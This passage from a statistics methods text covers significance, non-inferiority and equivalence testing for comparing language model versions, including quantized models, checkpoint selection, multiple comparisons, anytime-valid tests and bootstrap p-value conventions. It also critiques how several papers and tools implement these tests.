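Much recent work on detecting regressions concerns quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided exact McNemar test to compare quantized models with the originals on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. To check for false alarms, they reran an unquantized model four times, once with the identical command and three times with changes that should not matter, such as different hardware. Rounding errors changed whether the model answered correctly on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, but the test flagged none of the reruns.

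Their published standard errors also allow a non-inferiority test. Adding 1.645 standard errors to each drop gives the last column of the table below. The row labels name 8-bit formats for two sizes of the Llama model.

| Version | Drop in accuracy (points) | One-sided p-value for a drop | Upper end of 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, FP8 | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 8B, KV-FP8 | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 1.10 |
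| 70B, w8a8 | 0.61 | 0.00001 | 0.84 |
| 70B, KV-FP8 | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.52 |

The 70B w8a8 model is significantly worse than the original, but it is also shown to be acceptably close to it, using a margin of 1 point. Both results can hold because a large test set can establish that a loss is real and small.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original and applied an equivalence test, which uses two one-sided tests to rule out both a loss and a gain as large as the margin. With a margin of 2 points, 69% of comparisons in an older collection and 78% in a newer one were neither shown to be equivalent nor significantly different.

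Two models with equal scores can also differ on many items. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they answered different sets of items correctly. Opposing changes cancel in the average but still increase its standard error, so the number of items needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. Singh calculates that a typical comparison needs 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, which is harder.

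Those counts are right for a non-inferiority test but too low for equivalence. The formula gives each one-sided test 80% power, and equivalence requires passing both. If the true difference is zero, each test fails on a different 20% of data sets, so both pass on only 60%. Raising that to 80% takes about 39% more items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU.

### Who sets the margin, and how

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, so a reader cannot tell how large a loss in performance the claims rule out.

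Researchers have justified margins in several ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether eight models in one tier are equivalent. It uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between that tier and another was 30 to 48 points, and repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of language models as annotators, sets the margin at a fraction of the natural variation among human annotators. These comparisons give the reader a sense of scale, but they are not enough to justify a margin in a safety evaluation, where a loss can do harm even if it is small compared with the gap between models or with human disagreement.

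A safety margin should be based on the harm that the additional failures would cause. If the old version fails on 2% of prompts, even a margin of one percentage point allows failures to rise by half. If users send 100,000 similar prompts a day, that is up to 1,000 more failures daily. This may be tolerable when the failures are mildly rude answers but not when they help with weapons, so using one margin for every category is hard to defend. Test prompts are often much harder than ordinary traffic, so any estimate of real harm is uncertain, but even a rough estimate is a better basis for the margin than a round number.

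The people whose release depends on the result have a reason to prefer a wide margin, since halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. It would be better if a safety team or an outside body set the margin before anyone sees the scores. The choice depends on how much harm is acceptable, which can't be determined by statistics.

If nobody set a margin beforehand, the analyst can still report the upper end of the interval. In the example, the data exclude a rise of more than about 1.2 points. Choosing a margin after seeing that limit, such as 1.25 points, would let any update pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such limits as "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from demonstrations of equivalence. In one of its replications, the estimate was close to zero but the data excluded only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats that result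 as inconclusive.

Small regressions can also add up over successive updates. If five updates each raise the failure rate by 0.9 points, each could pass a test against its predecessor with a margin of 1 point, but the last would be 4.5 points worse than the original. Comparing every update with one fixed reference version prevents this.

### Testing the best of several checkpoints

Developers often save several checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different stages of training, and release the one with the highest score. Testing that checkpoint as if it had been the only candidate exaggerates the evidence that it is better.

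Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the old version, and each is compared with it in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The comparisons are correlated because they all use the old version's scores on the same items. When every pair of versions has equally correlated scores, any two of the differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that at least one is significant is about 25%, compared with 40% if the comparisons were independent. With this correlation, the highest-scoring checkpoint would be 1.1 standard errors ahead of the old version on average. For the running example's standard error of 0.030, that is more than 3 points of apparent improvement from selection alone.

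Neither the below-zero count nor the shift test accounts for picking the winner from ten checkpoints, because neither repeats that selection when resampling. The below-zero count keeps the winner's inflated difference in the data. The shift test removes it, but then simulates the chance variation of one checkpoint chosen beforehand rather than that of the largest difference among ten.

A bootstrap of the largest standardized difference does repeat it. For candidate k, let d_k be its observed difference from the old version and SE_k the standard error:

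1. Calculate t_k = d_k / SE_k for every candidate and note the largest value, T.
2. Draw n items with replacement, keeping the scores of all versions on each item together.
3. For every candidate, calculate t*_k = (d*_k − d_k) / SE*_k from this resample.
4. Record the largest of these values as T*.
5. Repeat. The p-value for the best candidate is the share of resamples in which T* is at least T.

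Subtracting each candidate's own d_k imposes the null hypothesis that no candidate differs from the old version. Drawing the same items for every version preserves the correlations between the candidates' differences. If the analyst drew separate items for each candidate, the differences would vary independently and T* would usually be too large. Dividing by the standard errors stops the noisiest candidate from dominating the maximum.

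When failures are rare, some resamples will have a standard error of zero. An alternative is to shuffle the scores of all versions, including the old one, within each item, keep the original standard errors, and again record the largest value. This assumes that all versions are exchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than equal averages.

Bonferroni's correction is simpler. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten checkpoints and a 5% level, each p-value would need to be below 0.005. Holm's method also divides the level by ten for the smallest p-value, but then divides it by nine for the next, by eight for the one after, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.04 and 0.30, Bonferroni gives one significant difference at the 5% level and Holm gives two. Holm never gives fewer, so there is little reason to prefer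 Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

Bonferroni and Holm are valid whatever the correlations between the differences, so they are stricter than necessary when the correlations are high. For ten candidates, Bonferroni requires a difference of 2.58 standard errors. The largest-difference bootstrap requires about 2.45 if the differences have a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.1 if the correlation is 0.9, as it might be for neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. Bonferroni and Holm also depend on very small p-values, where the bootstrap's errors are proportionally largest.

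The developer can avoid the correction by choosing the checkpoint on one set of items and testing it on another. An ordinary test is then valid, but each stage has fewer items.

### Several benchmarks and whole leaderboards

A developer who announces a regression whenever any of ten benchmarks shows a significant drop needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. The developer doesn't need this correction to claim that no benchmark has worsened by as much as its margin, because every test has to pass, including the test for any benchmark that really has worsened that much. Requiring every test to pass lowers power, however. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

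Kübler and colleagues give three tests for a drop across benchmarks. The first pools all the questions. The second combines the benchmarks' p-values using Fisher's method. The third compares the largest standardized drop on any benchmark with the largest drops in simulations that treat every discordant answer as a fair coin toss. This is a largest-difference test, and it can simulate each benchmark independently because the benchmarks have separate items. In their synthetic experiments, pooling had the most power when scores fell on every benchmark, and the largest-drop test had the most when scores fell on only one.

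They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. This affects their most striking result, the 0.29-point drop of the 70B KV-FP8 model, which they say can be "confidently" attributed to real degradation. Its p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. A Bonferroni correction for three tests multiplies the smallest by three, giving 0.075, and correcting for the other quantized models they tested would raise it further. Bonferroni is too strict for three tests of the same data, but the evidence for that drop is weaker than they suggest. The drops of 0.6 points or more remain convincing after any reasonable correction.

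The number of comparisons grows quickly when every version is compared with every other. With 15 systems there are 105 pairs, and Riezler and Maxwell calculate a 99.5% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. Their formula treats the pairs as independent. If the systems are equally good and their scores equally correlated, the chance is about 82%, still far above 5%.

Kotawala applied these corrections to the 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. Before correction, 11 of the 40 pairs had too few items for 80% power. With either Bonferroni or Holm, 14 did. Correcting for 40 tests raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors and multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11. The three extra pairs had gaps of more than 2 points. All seven pairs with smaller gaps already had too few items before correction, so the correction matters less here than the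 size of the benchmarks.

### Looking at the results more than once

A developer who checks the results as they arrive also makes several comparisons. Testing at the 5% level after every 20% of the items, and stopping at the first significant result, gives a Type I error rate of about 14%. More checks increase the rate. If the developer sets the schedule in advance, they can apply the largest-difference method to the planned checks instead of the checkpoints.

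An anytime-valid test allows any number of checks and any stopping rule. Kotawala's version, for yes/no scores, works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with one unit of money and bets on which version will succeed on each discordant item. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore declare a difference at the 5% level as soon as it does. Nobody knows beforehand how uneven the split will be, so the test averages over bets for many possible splits:

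e = average over θ of θ^b (1 − θ)^c / (1/2)^(b+c)

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant items won by each version so far, and θ is the assumed chance that the first version wins a discordant item.

In simulations of two pairs of equally good models, this test gave false positives 3.5% and 4.3% of the time. When the models differed, it needed on average about twice as many items as a test with a fixed sample size. Allowing for continuous checking left 14 of the 40 pairs unresolved, the same number as Bonferroni. On MMLU-Pro, it raised the number of unresolved pairs from four of nine to five.

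The gap between the extra MMLU-Pro pair, the models ranked fifth and sixth, is also unresolved but significant. One model was right on 1,680 questions that the other got wrong, and the other was right on 1,454 that the first got wrong. Kotawala writes that these data do not cross the anytime-valid threshold, but his formula gives e ≈ 79, well above the threshold of 20. The gap is unresolved only in terms of power, because reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 12,400 questions and the benchmark has 12,032.

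*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) combines repeated checking with a tolerance for small changes. Its test compares the distributions of a behaviour score, such as toxicity, from two versions of a model. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at most a chosen ε. This suits an auditor who monitors a deployed model and wants an alarm when behaviour has changed by more than ε, with few false alarms. It doesn't suit a developer deciding whether to approve a release, because a test run on too few prompts will also raise no alarm. The developer needs an anytime-valid upper limit on the rise in failures, and can stop testing once that limit falls below M.

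## How published papers and software build the test

A "paired bootstrap" p-value in a paper may come from the below-zero count, the shift test or even the sign-flip test. A citation may not identify the method either, because some software computes a different one from the one it cites.

### Translation software

Moses' *bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl* is a script distributed with Moses, a machine-translation toolkit. Its opening comment describes it as an implementation of Koehn's paired bootstrap, which counts how often the losing system wins. A later comment, from 2008, adds that the algorithm now follows Riezler and Maxwell and produces a p-value. The code runs a form of the shift test:

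1. Draw sentences with replacement, keeping both systems' translations of each, and compute both systems' scores.
2. Record the absolute difference between the two scores.
3. After 1,000 resamples, subtract the average of these absolute differences from each of them.
4. Count the results at or above the observed absolute difference, and divide by 1,000.

A paper that cites only Koehn for a p-value from this script therefore describes the wrong test.

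The script takes absolute values before centring, so its test is in effect one-sided. Graham and colleagues found the same flaw in Riezler and Maxwell's published algorithm. The absolute values also inflate the average that the script subtracts, because resamples in which the lower-scoring system wins count as positive. This makes p-values slightly too small when the gap is small. If the differences follow a normal curve, a gap of 1.60 standard errors gives p = 0.05, whereas an ordinary one-sided test needs 1.645. With two equally good systems, the script would give a p-value below 0.05 about 11% of the time. Doubling its p-values would reduce that rate to about 5.2%.

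The script has no option for a random seed, so a rerun gives a slightly different p-value. It prints a confidence interval for each system but none for the difference. Those intervals can be wrong for the NIST metric, because the script sorts the resampled scores as text, which puts 10.1 before 9.9.

sacreBLEU, a widely used tool for computing BLEU, offers both paired bootstrap resampling and paired approximate randomization. A paper that says only that it tested significance with sacreBLEU has not identified the test.

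### A framework for language models

Mitra (2026) points out in *Spark-LLM-Eval* that many evaluation frameworks report only a score for each model. Users of these frameworks have to save the item scores and write the test themselves.

One of the significance tests in Mitra's framework is called a "bootstrap permutation test". It randomly swaps the two models' labels on each item and never draws items with replacement, so it is a sign-flip test whose null hypothesis is that the models are exchangeable. Mitra defines the p-value as the share of differences after swapping "exceeding the observed difference", which leaves out ties and, read literally, covers only one direction. On the running example, this definition would give 0.014, while the two-sided p-value including ties is 0.065.

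The framework reserves this test for complex metrics and recommends McNemar's test for yes/no scores, so the ties will usually matter less than in that example. Its advice to use the Wilcoxon test for non-normal scores is a bigger concern. Those scores may be skewed, and in Urbano's simulations the Wilcoxon test's error rate under skewness grew with the number of items.

### Four recent papers

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* compares methods of generating training data, training ten models per method. It computes a one-sided p-value by counting the resamples in which the difference is zero or has the opposite sign to the observed difference. Each of the 1,000 resamples redraws the test examples but keeps the same ten models, so the p-values don't account for variation between training runs.

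The paper also gives a formula for the standard error that divides a standard deviation by the square root of the number of resamples. If this is the standard deviation of the resampled scores, the division is a mistake, because that standard deviation is already the standard error. Either way, the published figures can't have come from this formula, because one task's standard error of 2.47 points would imply a standard deviation of 78 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

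*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the software behind a metro ticket kiosk. Hendriks calls a difference significant when its 95% percentile interval excludes zero, which is equivalent to a two-sided test based on counting the resampled differences below zero. The paper gives the number of resamples (5,000), the random seed and the script name, and explains that the intervals cover only variation between test cases. But Hendriks resamples cases individually even though some scenarios recur in all six metro systems, so the intervals may be too narrow.

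Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, compare methods of grouping the occurrences of a word by meaning. They correctly describe the 2d rule as checking whether the resampled difference is higher than twice the observed one, but their formula reverses the inequality and defines the p-value as the share of resamples with d* ≤ 2d. On the running example, this would give 0.98 instead of about 0.02. The formula is right only if the analyst subtracts the better model's score from the worse one's, so that d is negative.

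The reversed sign may be only a misprint, but the paper also reports that, on nouns, two models that both score 72.3 differ significantly, while another pair 1.4 points apart do not. If the resampled differences were centred on the observed one, a gap close to zero would give a p-value near one half whichever way the inequality pointed.

A likely explanation is that the resampled differences are not centred on d. Mosolova and colleagues rebuild the groups of occurrences in every resample, which suggests that they draw individual occurrences. Repeated occurrences are identical, so they tend to end up in the same group, which could change some models' scores more than others. Publishing the average of the resampled differences next to d would show whether the centre shifted.

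Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, test whether a model's answers on a sensitive topic deviate from those of other models, for example by being evasive. Another language model rates the answers, and the test compares median deviations. The null hypothesis is that the audited model deviates no more than the others, so the direction of the test is set by the audit question rather than the scores.

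Ties strongly affect the p-value here because medians of whole-number ratings are often equal. In a control comparison on topics sensitive in the United States, both medians were 0, the interval ran from 0 to 0 and the p-value was 1.0000. Leaving out ties would have made the p-value almost 0, which would have looked like strong evidence of deviation.

The table below summarizes these tests as the code or the text defines them.

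| Source | What varies | Centre of the differences | Ties | Direction | Left to the user or reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses | Sentences drawn | About zero, after subtracting the average absolute difference | Counted | One tail, for whichever system scored higher | Doubling the p-value; replacing p = 0 |
| Mitra | Model labels swapped on each item | Zero | Left out | One tail | Adding ties and the other tail |
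| *Contrastive Decoding* | Test examples drawn | Observed difference | Counted | One tail, for the observed winner | Doubling the p-value; variation between training runs |
| Hendriks | Test cases drawn | Observed difference | An interval that touches zero is not significant | Two-sided | Correcting for several comparisons |
| Mosolova and colleagues | Development set drawn, apparently by occurrence | Assumed to be the observed difference | Left out in the description, counted in the formula | One tail | Working out the order of subtraction and the intended inequality |
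| Arbabi and Kerschbaum | Questions drawn | Observed difference | Counted | One tail, fixed by the audit question | Correcting for several comparisons |

### Choosing the direction after seeing the scores

An analyst who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing which model scored higher can get a false positive in either direction. As with Koehn's rule, a test at the 5% level then has a Type I error rate of about 10%. The p-value is the smaller of the two one-sided values, so it is rarely much above 0.5, and doubling it corrects the error rate.

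In one of Hendriks's comparisons, a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.95 points below an untuned model with 35 billion, with an interval from −1.91 to +0.01. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant. Under a normal approximation, the two-sided p-value is about 0.052, but a one-sided test in the observed direction would give 0.026, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

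*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* uses one star for a one-sided p-value below 0.05 and two stars for one below 0.01. The single star for a test of world knowledge therefore corresponds to a two-sided p-value between 0.02 and 0.10, which may exceed 0.05. The paper's separate rule, which requires the 95% interval to exclude zero, does not have this problem.

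A one-sided test is legitimate if the question fixes the direction before anyone sees the scores. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's question does this, and so does the question of a developer who will act only on a rise in failures. Readers can often check from the p-values whether the direction was fixed in advance. If it was, some p-values should be well above 0.5, as many of Arbabi and Kerschbaum's are. If a table has many non-significant one-sided p-values and none is above about 0.5, the direction was probably chosen to match the data.

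### Why the p-value should never be zero

Let B be the number of resamples or random swaps, and c the number that are at least as extreme as the observed difference. The usual formula for the p-value is

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both c and B counts the observed difference as one more draw. If it came from the same null distribution as the B simulated differences, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that c or fewer simulated differences are at least as large as the observed one would then be at most (c + 1)/(B + 1). Dividing c by B instead gives a p-value of zero whenever the observed difference ranks first, which can happen by chance.

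The ranking argument is exact for the sign-flip test. For the shift test, the null distribution is an estimate, so adding one can't correct errors in its spread or shape. The argument doesn't apply to the below-zero count, because its resamples centre on the observed difference. Adding one to that count still prevents a p-value of zero.

A p-value of zero means that the simulation had too few resamples to measure the tail. If none of 1,000 resamples is extreme enough, the share in an unlimited simulation could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three also used for test sets with no failures. Reporting zero would also let a result pass any correction for multiple comparisons.

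Readers can sometimes recognize the smallest possible p-value in a published paper. Arbabi and Kerschbaum report a p-value of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ for all eight combinations of judge and rating scale on topics sensitive in China. They used 20,000 resamples, and 1/20,001 rounds to that figure. This probably means that no resample reversed the finding in any of the eight tests, and the p-values can't show which combination gave the strongest evidence.

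*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* marks p < 0.001 with three stars. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or 0.000999, so a result gets three stars only when c is 0. A comparison whose p-value would be 0.002 with unlimited resamples has a 14% chance of getting three stars.

### How many resamples are enough

The simulated share varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/B). The last column below applies this formula to the two-sided shift test on the running example, which has a p-value of 0.053.

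| Resamples | Smallest p-value | Typical error at p = 0.05 | Typical error at p = 0.01 | Chance that 0.053 comes out below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.003 | About 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | About 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | Almost none |

With 1,000 resamples, an analyst who tried a few random seeds would probably find one that made the running example significant. A different seed could also make the difference significant in Hendriks's comparison with an interval ending at +0.01, because with 5,000 resamples the end of that interval has a simulation error of about 0.02 points.

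*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* gives a formula for choosing the number of resamples. To keep the typical error within a fraction ε of the p-value, the analyst needs

B = (1 − p) / (ε² p)

Estimating a p-value of 0.05 with an error of 1% of its value takes 190,000 resamples. Allowing an error of 10% reduces this to 1,900, but a p-value of 0.001 needs about 100,000 for the same relative error. The study used 1 million because it examined very small significance levels. Doubling a one-sided p-value also doubles its simulation error.

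Ten thousand resamples are enough for most single comparisons, and 100,000 are better when the p-value is close to the significance level. For averages, the extra resamples usually take very little time compared with running the models.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of resamples needed. With 105 pairs of systems, Bonferroni's method requires a p-value of at most 0.05/105, or about 0.00048. No pair can reach that with 1,000 resamples and the add-one rule. The test needs at least 2,099 resamples for any pair to pass, and many more for a stable result.

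### Testing the software on known data

When the documentation is unclear, a user can identify the test by running the software on a small data set with known answers. One suitable set is the earlier case of three failures against none on 500 prompts, with each failure scored 1 and every other result 0. With enough resamples, an average-based test should return approximately:

| Test | One-sided | Two-sided |
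|---|---|---|
| Below-zero count, ties included | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Shift test, ties included | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| Shift test, ties left out | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Sign-flip test, ties included | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Below-zero count or sign-flip test, ties left out | 0 | 0 |
| Share of resamples at or above d (a mistake) | 0.58 | – |

The add-one rule would turn the p-values of zero into 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of resamples. B should be at least 100,000, since some of the p-values are close together.

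Moses's method of centring also has a problem with yes/no scores, as this data set shows. The method subtracts the simulated average, which is slightly above d in some runs and slightly below it in others. Resamples at exactly 2d therefore count in about half of the runs, and the p-value is about 0.083 in those runs and 0.033 in the rest. Subtracting d itself avoids this. BLEU scores rarely tie exactly, so the problem hardly affects the script's intended use.

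### What a report should state

To let a reader reproduce the test, a report should give:

- the metric, the number of items and the order of subtraction
- the unit that the test draws or swaps, and anything it holds fixed, such as training seeds or sampled answers
- the exact counting rule, including any centring and the treatment of ties
- whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, and when the analyst chose the direction
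- the number of resamples, the random seed and whether the p-value uses the add-one rule
- the number of comparisons, any correction for them and any earlier selection of checkpoints
- the software version and the item scores, with cluster labels if items are related

For yes/no scores on independent items, the four counts in a table like the running example's can replace the item scores. In that example, it would be enough to say that the analyst drew 200 items with replacement 100,000 times, kept both versions' scores on each item together, and counted the resamples in which d* was at least 0.06 away from d in either direction. Anyone could reproduce the p-value of 0.053 from that description, the four counts, the seed and the add-one rule.
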